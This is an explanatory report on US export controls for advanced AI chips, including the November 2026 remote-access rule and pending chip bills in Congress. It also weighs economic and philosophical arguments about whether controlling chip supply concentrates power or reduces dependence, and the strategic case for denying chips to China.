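# Export controls on AI chips and tools: do they concentrate power or reduce dependence on one country?

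## What is restricted and who decides

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to supply certain goods, software or technology to certain buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the data-centre processors that train and run AI models, and to much of the machinery and software used to make such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. They apply well beyond goods shipped from the United States, because nearly every advanced chip in the world relies on some American design, tool or software.

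Arguments about whether these controls concentrate power or reduce dependence tend to treat three questions as one. The first is whether the controls concentrate power in the United States by letting Washington choose who may have large amounts of computing power ("compute"). The second is whether wider access to American chips would make other countries less dependent on the United States, where dependence means the loss a buyer would suffer if the supplier stopped selling, after switching to the best substitutes. The third is whether refusing to sell pushes buyers to build their own supply and so become independent. The answers may support different conclusions. A country that may buy all the chips it likes can have plenty of compute and still depend wholly on the seller, and a refusal that increases American power this year may produce a rival supplier a decade later.

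Most people who debate these export controls hold one of three positions. Advocates of strategic denial want the United States and its allies to withhold the best chips and tools from rival states, above all China, to preserve a military and economic lead. Advocates of wide sales want American chips, software and models to spread as widely as possible, so that other countries build on them rather than on Chinese ones. Others want countries besides the United States and China to own data centres, models and perhaps one day chips that neither power can switch off.

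### From chip design to AI model

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the world's advanced AI chips and supplies CUDA, the programming software that most developers use to run AI on them. AMD, its nearest American competitor, sells similar chips, and Google designs its own. All three companies lay out their circuits with specialised design software, and the two leading vendors of that software, Synopsys and Cadence, are also American.

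Making AI chips depends on companies in several countries. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon wafers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the leading makers of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of material on the wafer. TSMC of Taiwan buys all these types of equipment and is the dominant foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Each AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix of South Korea leads that market, ahead of Samsung, also South Korean, and the American company Micron.

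The finished chips go into data centres by the thousand. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the most chips and rent out much of the computing capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the leading models in data centres like these.

American companies dominate the two ends of the supply chain, while Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies hold most of the middle. No country, including the United States, can make a leading AI chip alone. Washington's control over the supply depends partly on allies' cooperation and partly on its claim to legal authority over what foreign factories make with American technology.

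### How American law reaches a foreign chip

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to regulate exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. BIS can act quickly because the Act lets it change the controls without prior notice or public comment, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

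BIS uses four instruments, and a single sale can trigger several of them. The control list defines which goods need a licence. AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and the servers that contain them fall under 4A090. BIS decides whether a chip belongs under 3A090 by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. A TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to put a chip in the most tightly controlled category.

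The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that cannot receive American goods without a licence. End-use rules depend on what the buyer will do with an item, so the same machine may need a licence for one factory but not for another. The foreign direct product rule extends the other three to items made outside the United States. Such an item falls under American law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Since leading foundries all use American tools, the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip. A foreign-made chip classified under 3A090 stays subject to the rules even after a foreign company builds it into a board or server, according to a summary of current law in the National Law Review (2026).

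Under rules in force since November 2026, a foundry in Taiwan that makes an advanced AI chip for an Israeli designer needs a US licence to ship the chip to any destination, unless BIS has already approved the designer. This applies even if no American firm is party to the deal. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel because it is not among the places whose designers can count as "authorized", and the law firm expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers without individual approval.

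### Four years of rules

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued the rule that later controls build on. It covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines, and added end-use restrictions and foreign direct product rules. It also restricted what American citizens and companies could do for Chinese chipmaking anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) points out that this restriction applied even where no goods under American jurisdiction were involved.

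The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed from the test and added "performance density", TPP divided by the area of the chip. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the density measure was meant to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip with a larger number of small ones.

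The same revision extended the licence requirement to some forty countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. BIS would presume approval for most of these, but denial for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations). The requirement now also depended on where a company's ultimate parent was based, as well as on the destination, so a subsidiary in Singapore with an ultimate parent in Beijing needed a licence just as the parent did.

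In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, added two more foreign direct product rules, and put 140 more names on the Entity List. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says the new controls were meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry. In its last week, the Biden administration issued two further rules. One required foundries and chip packagers to investigate whom they were really producing for. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have sorted the world into tiers with different access to American chips.

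The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it, then took eighteen months to write a replacement. The gap confused exporters because the Diffusion Rule had moved older provisions to new places in the regulations, including the license requirement based on where a company is headquartered, and it was unclear whether the promise not to enforce covered those too. In June 2026, BIS confirmed that the headquarters requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

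Policy towards China meanwhile loosened in places. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. In September 2025 it had extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies, but it suspended that rule less than two months after it took effect, as part of a trade truce. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

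### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Throughout this period, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent one, because the control applied to the physical chip rather than to its use over a network. The company could use a chip in a Malaysian data centre without the chip leaving Malaysia. According to a National Law Review commentary on the new rule (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there served customers in China. Some of the chips themselves probably went on to China too.

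The answer came in an interim final rule, a kind of regulation that binds at once while the agency collects comments on it. BIS made it public in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Who decided on it is a little unusual. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the departments disagreed about issuing it at all. (The "super intelligence" of the title is the administration's term for what earlier rules called AI.)

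The centrepiece is a new end-use control on data centres. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the seller knows that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a Group D:5 country. That group has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran. Twelve million divided by the H100's 15,832 is just under 758, so the limit is roughly 750 such chips, and fewer of the newer ones:

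| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

These are the National Law Review's calculations, because BIS published no hardware equivalents. The limit is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips or more that developers use to train leading models. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive more than twice the limit each year without a licence. An operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading customers across several sites, because it applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers" that pool their work over a network.

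The control depends heavily on what counts as "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. The new rule goes further and makes sellers responsible for learning about their customers' customers. A chip supplier must obtain the data centre's own customer checks, including checks on who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre will not or cannot supply them, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. The control also applies to demand that passes through intermediaries, so a Japanese or Emirati firm that rents compute to train a model for a Chinese company counts as Chinese demand. BIS will judge licence applications case by case.

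Two gaps remain. The first is a deliberate exemption for compute that serves only a "commercial recommender system", the software that ranks products or posts for online shops and social media, if the exporter reports it. Systems that generate new text, images or code do not qualify. The second is that the text does not reach a Chinese company that rents compute from an American site, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported.

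The rule's second main provision now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the intended use, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor. Approval depends partly on how good the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists what BIS says may follow if a government tolerates evasion: import restrictions, new licence requirements, a downgrade of the country's export-control status and Entity List designations for the foreign companies or people involved. The United Arab Emirates has separate terms, under which only pre-approved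 parties are exempt from the licence requirement.

Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement as long as the supplier files monthly reports. A Malaysian operator must wait for a US licence to build a data centre in Malaysia, while Microsoft or Amazon can equip one there without a licence. The measure targets smuggling, but it also gives American companies an advantage over local ones in owning compute abroad. How long the advantage will last is uncertain, since Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) mentions recent remarks by the president about restricting American companies' data centres abroad.

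The rule also covers chips already in place. If a foreign data centre starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence even though the hardware has not moved. Whoever holds the chips must obtain the licence, even an operator that had no part in importing them. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

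The rule repeals the Diffusion Rule's country tiers, its control on the trained parameters of AI models and several of its exemptions. But BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and the existing technical thresholds for controlled chips. It also restored the older licence requirements for the countries covered in 2023.

### Whether BIS may regulate rented compute

For years BIS held that its export controls did not cover renting out computing power. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user, so there is no export to control. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its authority to cloud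 access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale thinks this history suggests that BIS itself believed it needed a new statute, and that it leaves unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

The drafting partly answers the objection. On paper the licence applies to the chip, not the rental, and the 2018 Act plainly covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods. That reasoning is strong for a new shipment to a data centre that the seller knows has many Chinese customers. It is much weaker for a chip that has been in the same rack for two years when its owner signs up a new client, because the rule treats the new contract as a transfer even though the chip has neither moved nor changed owner. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

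BIS has also reinterpreted its 2023 rule, which restricted shipments "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. Most companies took this to mean shipments that such an entity would receive. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS says the phrase always covered a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the total compute, and it invites companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about earlier deployments "contestable". They are hard to reconcile with the advice of 2009 and 2014, and companies that relied on that advice when they built data centres now have to consider the risk of penalties. The courts have had little time to consider the dispute, and Congress may act before they rule.

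### What Congress may add

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. This was the last approval they needed from congressional leaders. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the chip bills have changed little, and that the defence bill has not yet passed but one has become law every year for half a century.

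For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would bar companies from selling China and other countries of concern chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. This would write into statute a decision now left to the administration. The bill also has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms, which could give the November rule some of the statutory basis that critics say it lacks. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies once argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible, but Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud customers outside the United States to run software that can locate their processors for government audits.

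The Match Act covers chipmaking machines, whose leading suppliers include foreign companies. It requires the administration to negotiate with key allies for a period and then impose controls directly on foreign toolmakers' sales to China. An earlier draft would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already installed there, but the current version allows it with the US government's permission.

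## How control of a supply becomes power over its buyers

A licence requirement gives a government power over a buyer only if the buyer would suffer without the goods. The economist Albert Hirschman set out the reasoning in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which he wrote with Germany's pressure on its neighbours before the Second World War in mind. Both sides gain from trade, but they would rarely lose equally if it stopped. The side that would lose less can demand something in return for continuing to trade, which Hirschman called the influence effect. The effect is strong when the weaker side cannot easily find other suppliers or customers. Hirschman advised small trading countries not to do too large a share of their trade with any one great power.

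According to the economist Barry Eichengreen, the book "sank like a stone". Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) recount in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* that political scientists took up its ideas in the 1970s and that economists have returned to them only recently.

Hirschman and most of his successors used existing trade flows as a stand-in for dependence. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, instead simulated a complete break in trade between every possible pair of 80 economies. In the median pair, one country's loss was more than four times the other's. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less. The United States was the stronger side in all 79 of its pairs, including the one with China, with which it runs a trade deficit. Much of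 the imbalance comes from size, because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy.

### Power over other people's trade

Hirschman's account covers two countries that trade with each other, so it does not explain how the United States can stop a Taiwanese foundry from shipping a chip to the Israeli company that designed it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) attributes this kind of power to the structure of economic networks. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and a service such as a payment system becomes more useful as more people join it. As a result, a few companies become hubs that almost everyone else has to go through. These companies built their positions for profit, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it for other purposes.

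A state that controls a network's hub can cut others off from it or penalise them for using it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponised interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

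The state needs domestic institutions that can give the necessary orders, as well as authority over the hub. Farrell and Newman compare two cases. The United States and its allies could monitor financial messaging and also expel banks from it. On the internet, the United States could gather information but had no institution with the power to demand that other countries be cut off.

The United States has the legal authority to control AI chip exports, through the foreign direct product rule, and an agency to enforce the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The customer checks required since November 2026 add a good deal of monitoring. Farrell and Newman exclude from their argument commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure, but advanced AI chips have few suppliers, and developers' shared use of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, gives the company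 something like a network.

Scholars disagree about how long such power lasts. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected networks to develop several hubs and become less lopsided. Farrell and Newman think networks become more lopsided, though they claim only that networks resist change in the short to medium term. Their two detailed cases are services, where exclusion hurts immediately. A data centre that can't buy more chips can still use the ones it owns, and its loss grows as they age.

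### What a threat is worth

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) turns these ideas into a mathematical model with one dominant state, the "hegemon", and many other countries. Each government first sets taxes and subsidies for its own firms. The hegemon then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer: comply with a demand, or lose access to everything the hegemon controls. The demand may be for money, limits on trade with others, or a political concession.

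Suppose a firm earns 100 a year with the hegemon's input and 40 with the best substitute. It will accept a demand only if complying costs it 60 a year or less. In the model's terms, the firm complies if V − T ≥ V°, where V is its profit with access, T is the cost of the demand, and V° is its profit without access. The hegemon's power is the gap V − V°. If the firm's own government subsidises a substitute that lets the firm earn 70, the most the hegemon can demand falls to 30.

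The hegemon can widen the gap by making its input more valuable or by making the alternatives worse. Cheap exports can do both. Clayton and colleagues give the example of China's manufacturing, where low prices win foreign markets and discourage other countries from building their own factories, which makes a later threat to stop selling more serious. American chips could work the same way, so selling them widely at low prices may increase American power.

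A threat to cut off a supply is weaker when the buyer can find substitutes. In their 2025 article, Clayton and colleagues observe that withholding ASML's lithography machines from China gives power only to the extent that China cannot buy or build a close substitute.

A state can also choose whether to threaten firms or their governments. To keep ASML's machines out of China, for example, the United States could press either the company or the Dutch government (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*). Firms are often easier to push because each considers only its own costs and ignores how its compliance weakens the others. Pressing a government lets the coercing state combine its leverage across industries, for instance by threatening one industry's supplies to change what another buys. The Match Act would press allied governments first and then their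 toolmakers.

A government can also use its control of a supply for strategic denial, which means refusing to sell so that the buyer goes without. It then gives up both the sales and the leverage that continued sales would have brought, whereas a government that only threatens to cut off supply hopes the buyer will comply and keep buying. Washington cannot threaten to withdraw a chip from a Chinese company that was never allowed to buy it, although it can offer access in exchange for something.

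### Why the last few per cent matter most

Power rises faster and faster as one supplier approaches control of the whole supply. How fast depends on how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ: if one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's, buyers cut their purchases from it by about σ% relative to the other. In the kind of model Clayton and colleagues use, the cost of a mixed basket of imports is

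P = (Σ aₖ pₖ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ)),

where pₖ is supplier k's price and aₖ reflects how much buyers value its product. Each supplier's share of spending equals its share of the sum in brackets. If a supplier with share s disappears and the other prices stay the same, the sum shrinks to (1−s) of what it was. The cost of the basket is therefore multiplied by

(1−s)^(−1/(σ−1)).

This is the paper's formula for σ above 1, which the table below illustrates. The outer columns use the paper's values for σ, 1.78 for financial services and 6 for all other goods and services. The middle column uses 3, chosen for convenience. Clayton and colleagues give no value for AI chips.

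| Share of imports lost | Cost multiple, σ = 1.78 | Cost multiple, σ = 3 | Cost multiple, σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 19 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 47 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

At a σ of 3, losing a supplier with 10% of the market raises costs by about 5%. But losing one with 85% multiplies costs by 2.6, and losing one with 95% multiplies them by 4.5. A competitor can therefore protect buyers a great deal while it is still small. Clayton and colleagues argue that an alternative with a tenth of the market is enough for a small or medium-sized economy to resist much of the pressure from a dominant supplier. The buyer does not become equally dependent on the newcomer, because the newcomer gains only part of the power that the first supplier loses.

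The formula covers only imports. A country that can make some of its own chips is less exposed. If it spends half its chip budget at home and the elasticity of substitution between home and foreign chips is 1.5, losing a supplier of 95% of its imports would multiply its overall chip costs by 1.8 instead of 4.5.

A more serious limitation is that the remaining suppliers in the formula can sell as much as anyone wants at the old price, so costs rise only because their products are imperfect replacements. Suppose a buyer gets 80 of its 100 chips from one company and 20 from another whose factories are full. If the first company stops selling, the formula gives a cost multiple of 2.2, but the buyer is left with 20 chips unless it can outbid the second company's other customers. The formula therefore understates the harm while other suppliers cannot expand. Bhattathiripad and Veetil's simulations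 are closer to this case because prices are fixed, no supplier can exceed its earlier sales, and buyers have to share the available supply.

Clayton and colleagues' model may overstate the long-run harm of a cut-off because it allows for firms choosing new inputs but not for a country building a new industry in response. Their estimates of actual power also put all goods and non-financial services in a single category, so they are a poor guide to the power that comes from one product, such as an AI chip.

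### Self-protection and self-restraint

In the model, governments that expect threats prepare too much for them. The simplest version concerns a payment system that works better the more countries use it. Each government knows that the hegemon will later demand everything the country's firms gain from using the shared foreign system instead of a domestic one. Using the foreign system also keeps the domestic one small and inefficient. So each government subsidises its own system and bans the foreign one.

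Each country that leaves makes the shared system less useful to those who remain, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". Every country ends up worse off than if there had been no coercion and no defence against it. In the general version of the model, governments need not withdraw completely, but they still ignore the harm their self-protection does to others. The result depends on economies of scale or similar effects. Chips surely have them, since designing a processor and writing its software costs about the same for a thousand buyers as for a million. A dozen national chip programmes could therefore leave every country with worse and more expensive chips.

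The paper suggests that countries could avoid much of this waste by diversifying only where one supplier is close to controlling everything. The hegemon can also reduce the waste by limiting its demands. If it is free to demand 60 from the firm that earns 100 with access and 40 without, the firm's government has no reason to allow the dependence, and the hegemon gets nothing. If the hegemon can commit to taking only 10, the firm keeps 90, its government lets it keep buying, and the hegemon collects 10 every year. Clayton and colleagues see international organisations such as the World Trade Organization partly as sets of rules that a powerful state accepts because they keep others in its network.

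A promise of access has to be believable, which is difficult when BIS can change American chip controls without notice. Congress could make the promise more durable by writing it into law, but the AI Overwatch Act would commit the government to refusing some sales and would not guarantee anyone access.

The case for self-restraint also assumes that the hegemon wants to keep its customers. If Washington's main worry is what the Chinese military would do with the chips, keeping China as a customer matters much less to it. The model also has only one hegemon, and the paper leaves competition between several for future work, so the model cannot show how China's presence as a rival supplier would change American behaviour.

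### Power held and power abused

A supplier may have this power and never use it. Whether buyers still have grounds for complaint depends on what makes power wrong. One answer is that power does harm only when someone abuses it, by cutting off a buyer without good reason or by extracting unfair terms. On this view, a Malaysian data-centre operator whose licences are all approved has suffered only paperwork and delay.

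The other answer relies on the idea of domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit revived in *Republicanism* (1997). People are dominated when they are subject to someone else's unchecked will, even if that person treats them well. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may go years without a blow or a harsh order, but only because the master is kind, so the slave has to keep him content. The Malaysian operator is far freer than a slave, but it too has reason to keep Washington content, and so does its government, whose cooperation on enforcement affects the licences.

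On this view, harmful control is the power to cut off others or dictate terms to them without effective limits, whether or not anyone has used it. This definition suits the dispute over chips better, because a country must decide whether to build its own supply years before it can know how the supplier will behave. A good substitute limits the supplier's power by reducing the loss it can threaten. Rules that the supplier cannot change alone restrict when it may refuse to sell, and a buyer that controls something the supplier needs can retaliate. A supplier country's good record is not a limit, because its next government may have different intentions.

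If Nvidia declines to sell its chips to a country it has never supplied, it can fairly argue that it has no obligation to sell and that the country is no worse off than if Nvidia did not exist. That argument is much weaker when the country has built its industry around the supply, and weaker still when a government stops foreign companies from trading with each other, as the US government now can under American law.

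Under this definition, every large supplier dominates its buyers to some degree, which depends on how much the buyers could lose and how strong the limits on the supplier are. Even if American control is harmful, it does not follow that Washington should give it up, because a government that cares about domination must also consider who would hold the power next. If China took over as the sole supplier of advanced chips, it would dominate buyers instead, whereas two competing suppliers would leave them less exposed to either.

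### Selling and refusing over time

The effects of selling and of refusing to sell change as buyers find substitutes. In the table, the short run is the period before a new supplier can produce in quantity, and the long run is the period after that.

| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| **Sell** | Buyers gain compute. The seller gains leverage, because it now has something to withdraw. | Dependence deepens if cheap imports keep alternatives small. It eases if buyers develop other sources or the seller accepts binding limits. |
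| **Refuse** | Buyers lose compute, and lose most where other suppliers have no spare capacity. The seller gives up sales and the leverage that comes with them. | Refused buyers pay for substitutes, and others may do so as a precaution. The seller's power falls sharply if even a modest rival emerges, and lasts if none does. |

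## The case for denying advanced chips to rival states

Advocates of strategic denial accept the drawbacks of refusing to sell because they fear what a rival could do with the chips. They argue that advanced AI will bring military and intelligence power, that building and running it takes vast amounts of compute, and that the United States and its allies control most of the supply. They conclude that the allies can keep a rival behind during the years that matter most by refusing to sell. Advocates disagree about how long those years will last and how much a chip shortage can achieve on its own.

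### From a modest lead to the largest possible one

Before 2022 the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned this "sliding scale" approach in a speech on 16 September 2022, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He argued that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips because so many other technologies depend on them. Under the earlier approach, the government could release a chip for export once newer ones had overtaken it, but a government seeking the largest possible lead has reason to withhold the old chip for as long as a rival would find it useful.

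BIS issued its first broad chip controls three weeks later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it gave more specific reasons than Sullivan had. BIS said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, and run calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. The controls covered the whole country because "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of removing barriers between civilian and defence industry, makes it hard for a seller to know where a chip will end up.

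BIS based its argument on weapons that China already had or was developing, while Sullivan argued for a general lead in computing, whatever its uses might turn out to be.

### American chips in Chinese weapons research

*Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), collects evidence that China's military and weapons researchers buy American chips. Georgetown University researchers reviewed 21,088 Chinese military procurement contracts from April to November 2020 and found that every contract for AI chips specified American products. The Wall Street Journal later found that China's top nuclear weapons research institute had repeatedly bought American graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI. American law already barred sales to military users. Allen says American companies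 obeyed the law but resellers inside China supplied the military anyway, and this is his main reason for supporting a ban on the whole country.

*2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI developer Anthropic, reports that the Chinese military has bought systems built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks.

The procurement records show that the Chinese military wanted American chips and could get them, but not how much the chips improved its weapons. A laboratory that simulates missiles needs far fewer chips than a company that trains leading AI models, and small orders are the easiest to smuggle. Denial is therefore least able to prevent the military uses that BIS cited, even though they are the best-documented reason for it. The larger argument for denial concerns AI systems that need millions of chips.

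### Why chips are the thing to withhold

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and cost less to build. Many people concluded that the controls had failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published the following week.

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers use more compute to train them. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and hardware also lower the cost of reaching any given level, which he guesses falls about fourfold a year. Developers put the savings into better models, so they spend as much as before or more. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with this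 trend and that American companies would soon match them. If one side has ten times the compute and both sides become four times as efficient, the first still has a tenfold advantage.

DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It had probably bought some before BIS restricted them and obtained others through smugglers. According to Amodei, the controls were not designed to stop purchases of that size. Smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would struggle to hide a hundred billion. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Both the United States and China would have such systems if China could get that many chips; otherwise, only the United States and its allies would, at least for a while.

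Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, explained the focus on chips to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). China has a large pool of engineers, and in 2024 it added more than ten times as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States. Washington can do little about either. But the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers were probably making about a hundred times as many of them.

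In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argued that denying China chips works mainly in the long run. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, but he argued that China could still match the largest American training clusters of the time, about 100,000 chips, by concentrating its supply in one laboratory. It would no longer be able to do so once a single model needed millions of chips.

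Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the same lead as Amodei but is less confident that chip controls will secure it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he called the controls prescient but thought China could make adequate chips with older machines. He estimated that Huawei's chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, which a determined state could afford. In his view, China could then build power stations faster than the United States and steal the best training methods from poorly guarded American laboratories.

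Spies might also steal a finished model. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection and offers a possible reply, that China would probably lack the compute to run a stolen model at a competitive scale. The reply is good if the power of advanced AI comes from running millions of copies at once, but weaker if a few copies are enough to find the flaws in an enemy's software.

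### How long a lead, and what it is worth

Amodei's figures allow a rough estimate of how far behind a shortage of chips would leave China. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. If the follower's stock of chips stays the same, it reaches the leader's present level after

ln R / ln g years.

Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened the controls. With R = 11 and g = 4, the lag is 1.7 years. If China also doubled its compute every year, the lag would be about 1.2 years. Both fall within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic considers achievable. The actual lead in May 2026 was smaller, at least several months by Anthropic's account. The company blames the smaller lead on smuggling, chips rented abroad and distillation,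 which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

How much a lead of a year or two matters depends on how fast AI speeds up military progress. Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects "superintelligence", AI far more capable than any human, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a two-year lead would equal 20 ordinary years, about the lead the coalition had over Iraq. If AI only doubles the pace, the same lead would equal four years, which an army can make up for with numbers or better tactics.

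The lead could also grow. AI systems already help build their successors, so the side with better models may improve them faster. Amodei thinks this might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

However, armies and economies have historically taken years to absorb a new technology. They have to buy equipment, retrain people and change how they work, and by then a rival may have the same models. Anthropic thinks a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. That is plausible for software that finds security flaws, but much less so for drones, which have to be manufactured. Anthropic itself warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

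Sullivan's more recent case for the controls, in *The Tech High Ground* (2026), does not depend on a sudden leap. He describes a contest with no end date, in which production and wide adoption matter as much as invention. He still regards any relaxation of the chip controls as surrendering a decisive advantage. But in a contest that lasts for decades, a rival has time to build its own supply, so the long-run disadvantages of denying it chips matter much more to his argument than to Amodei's.

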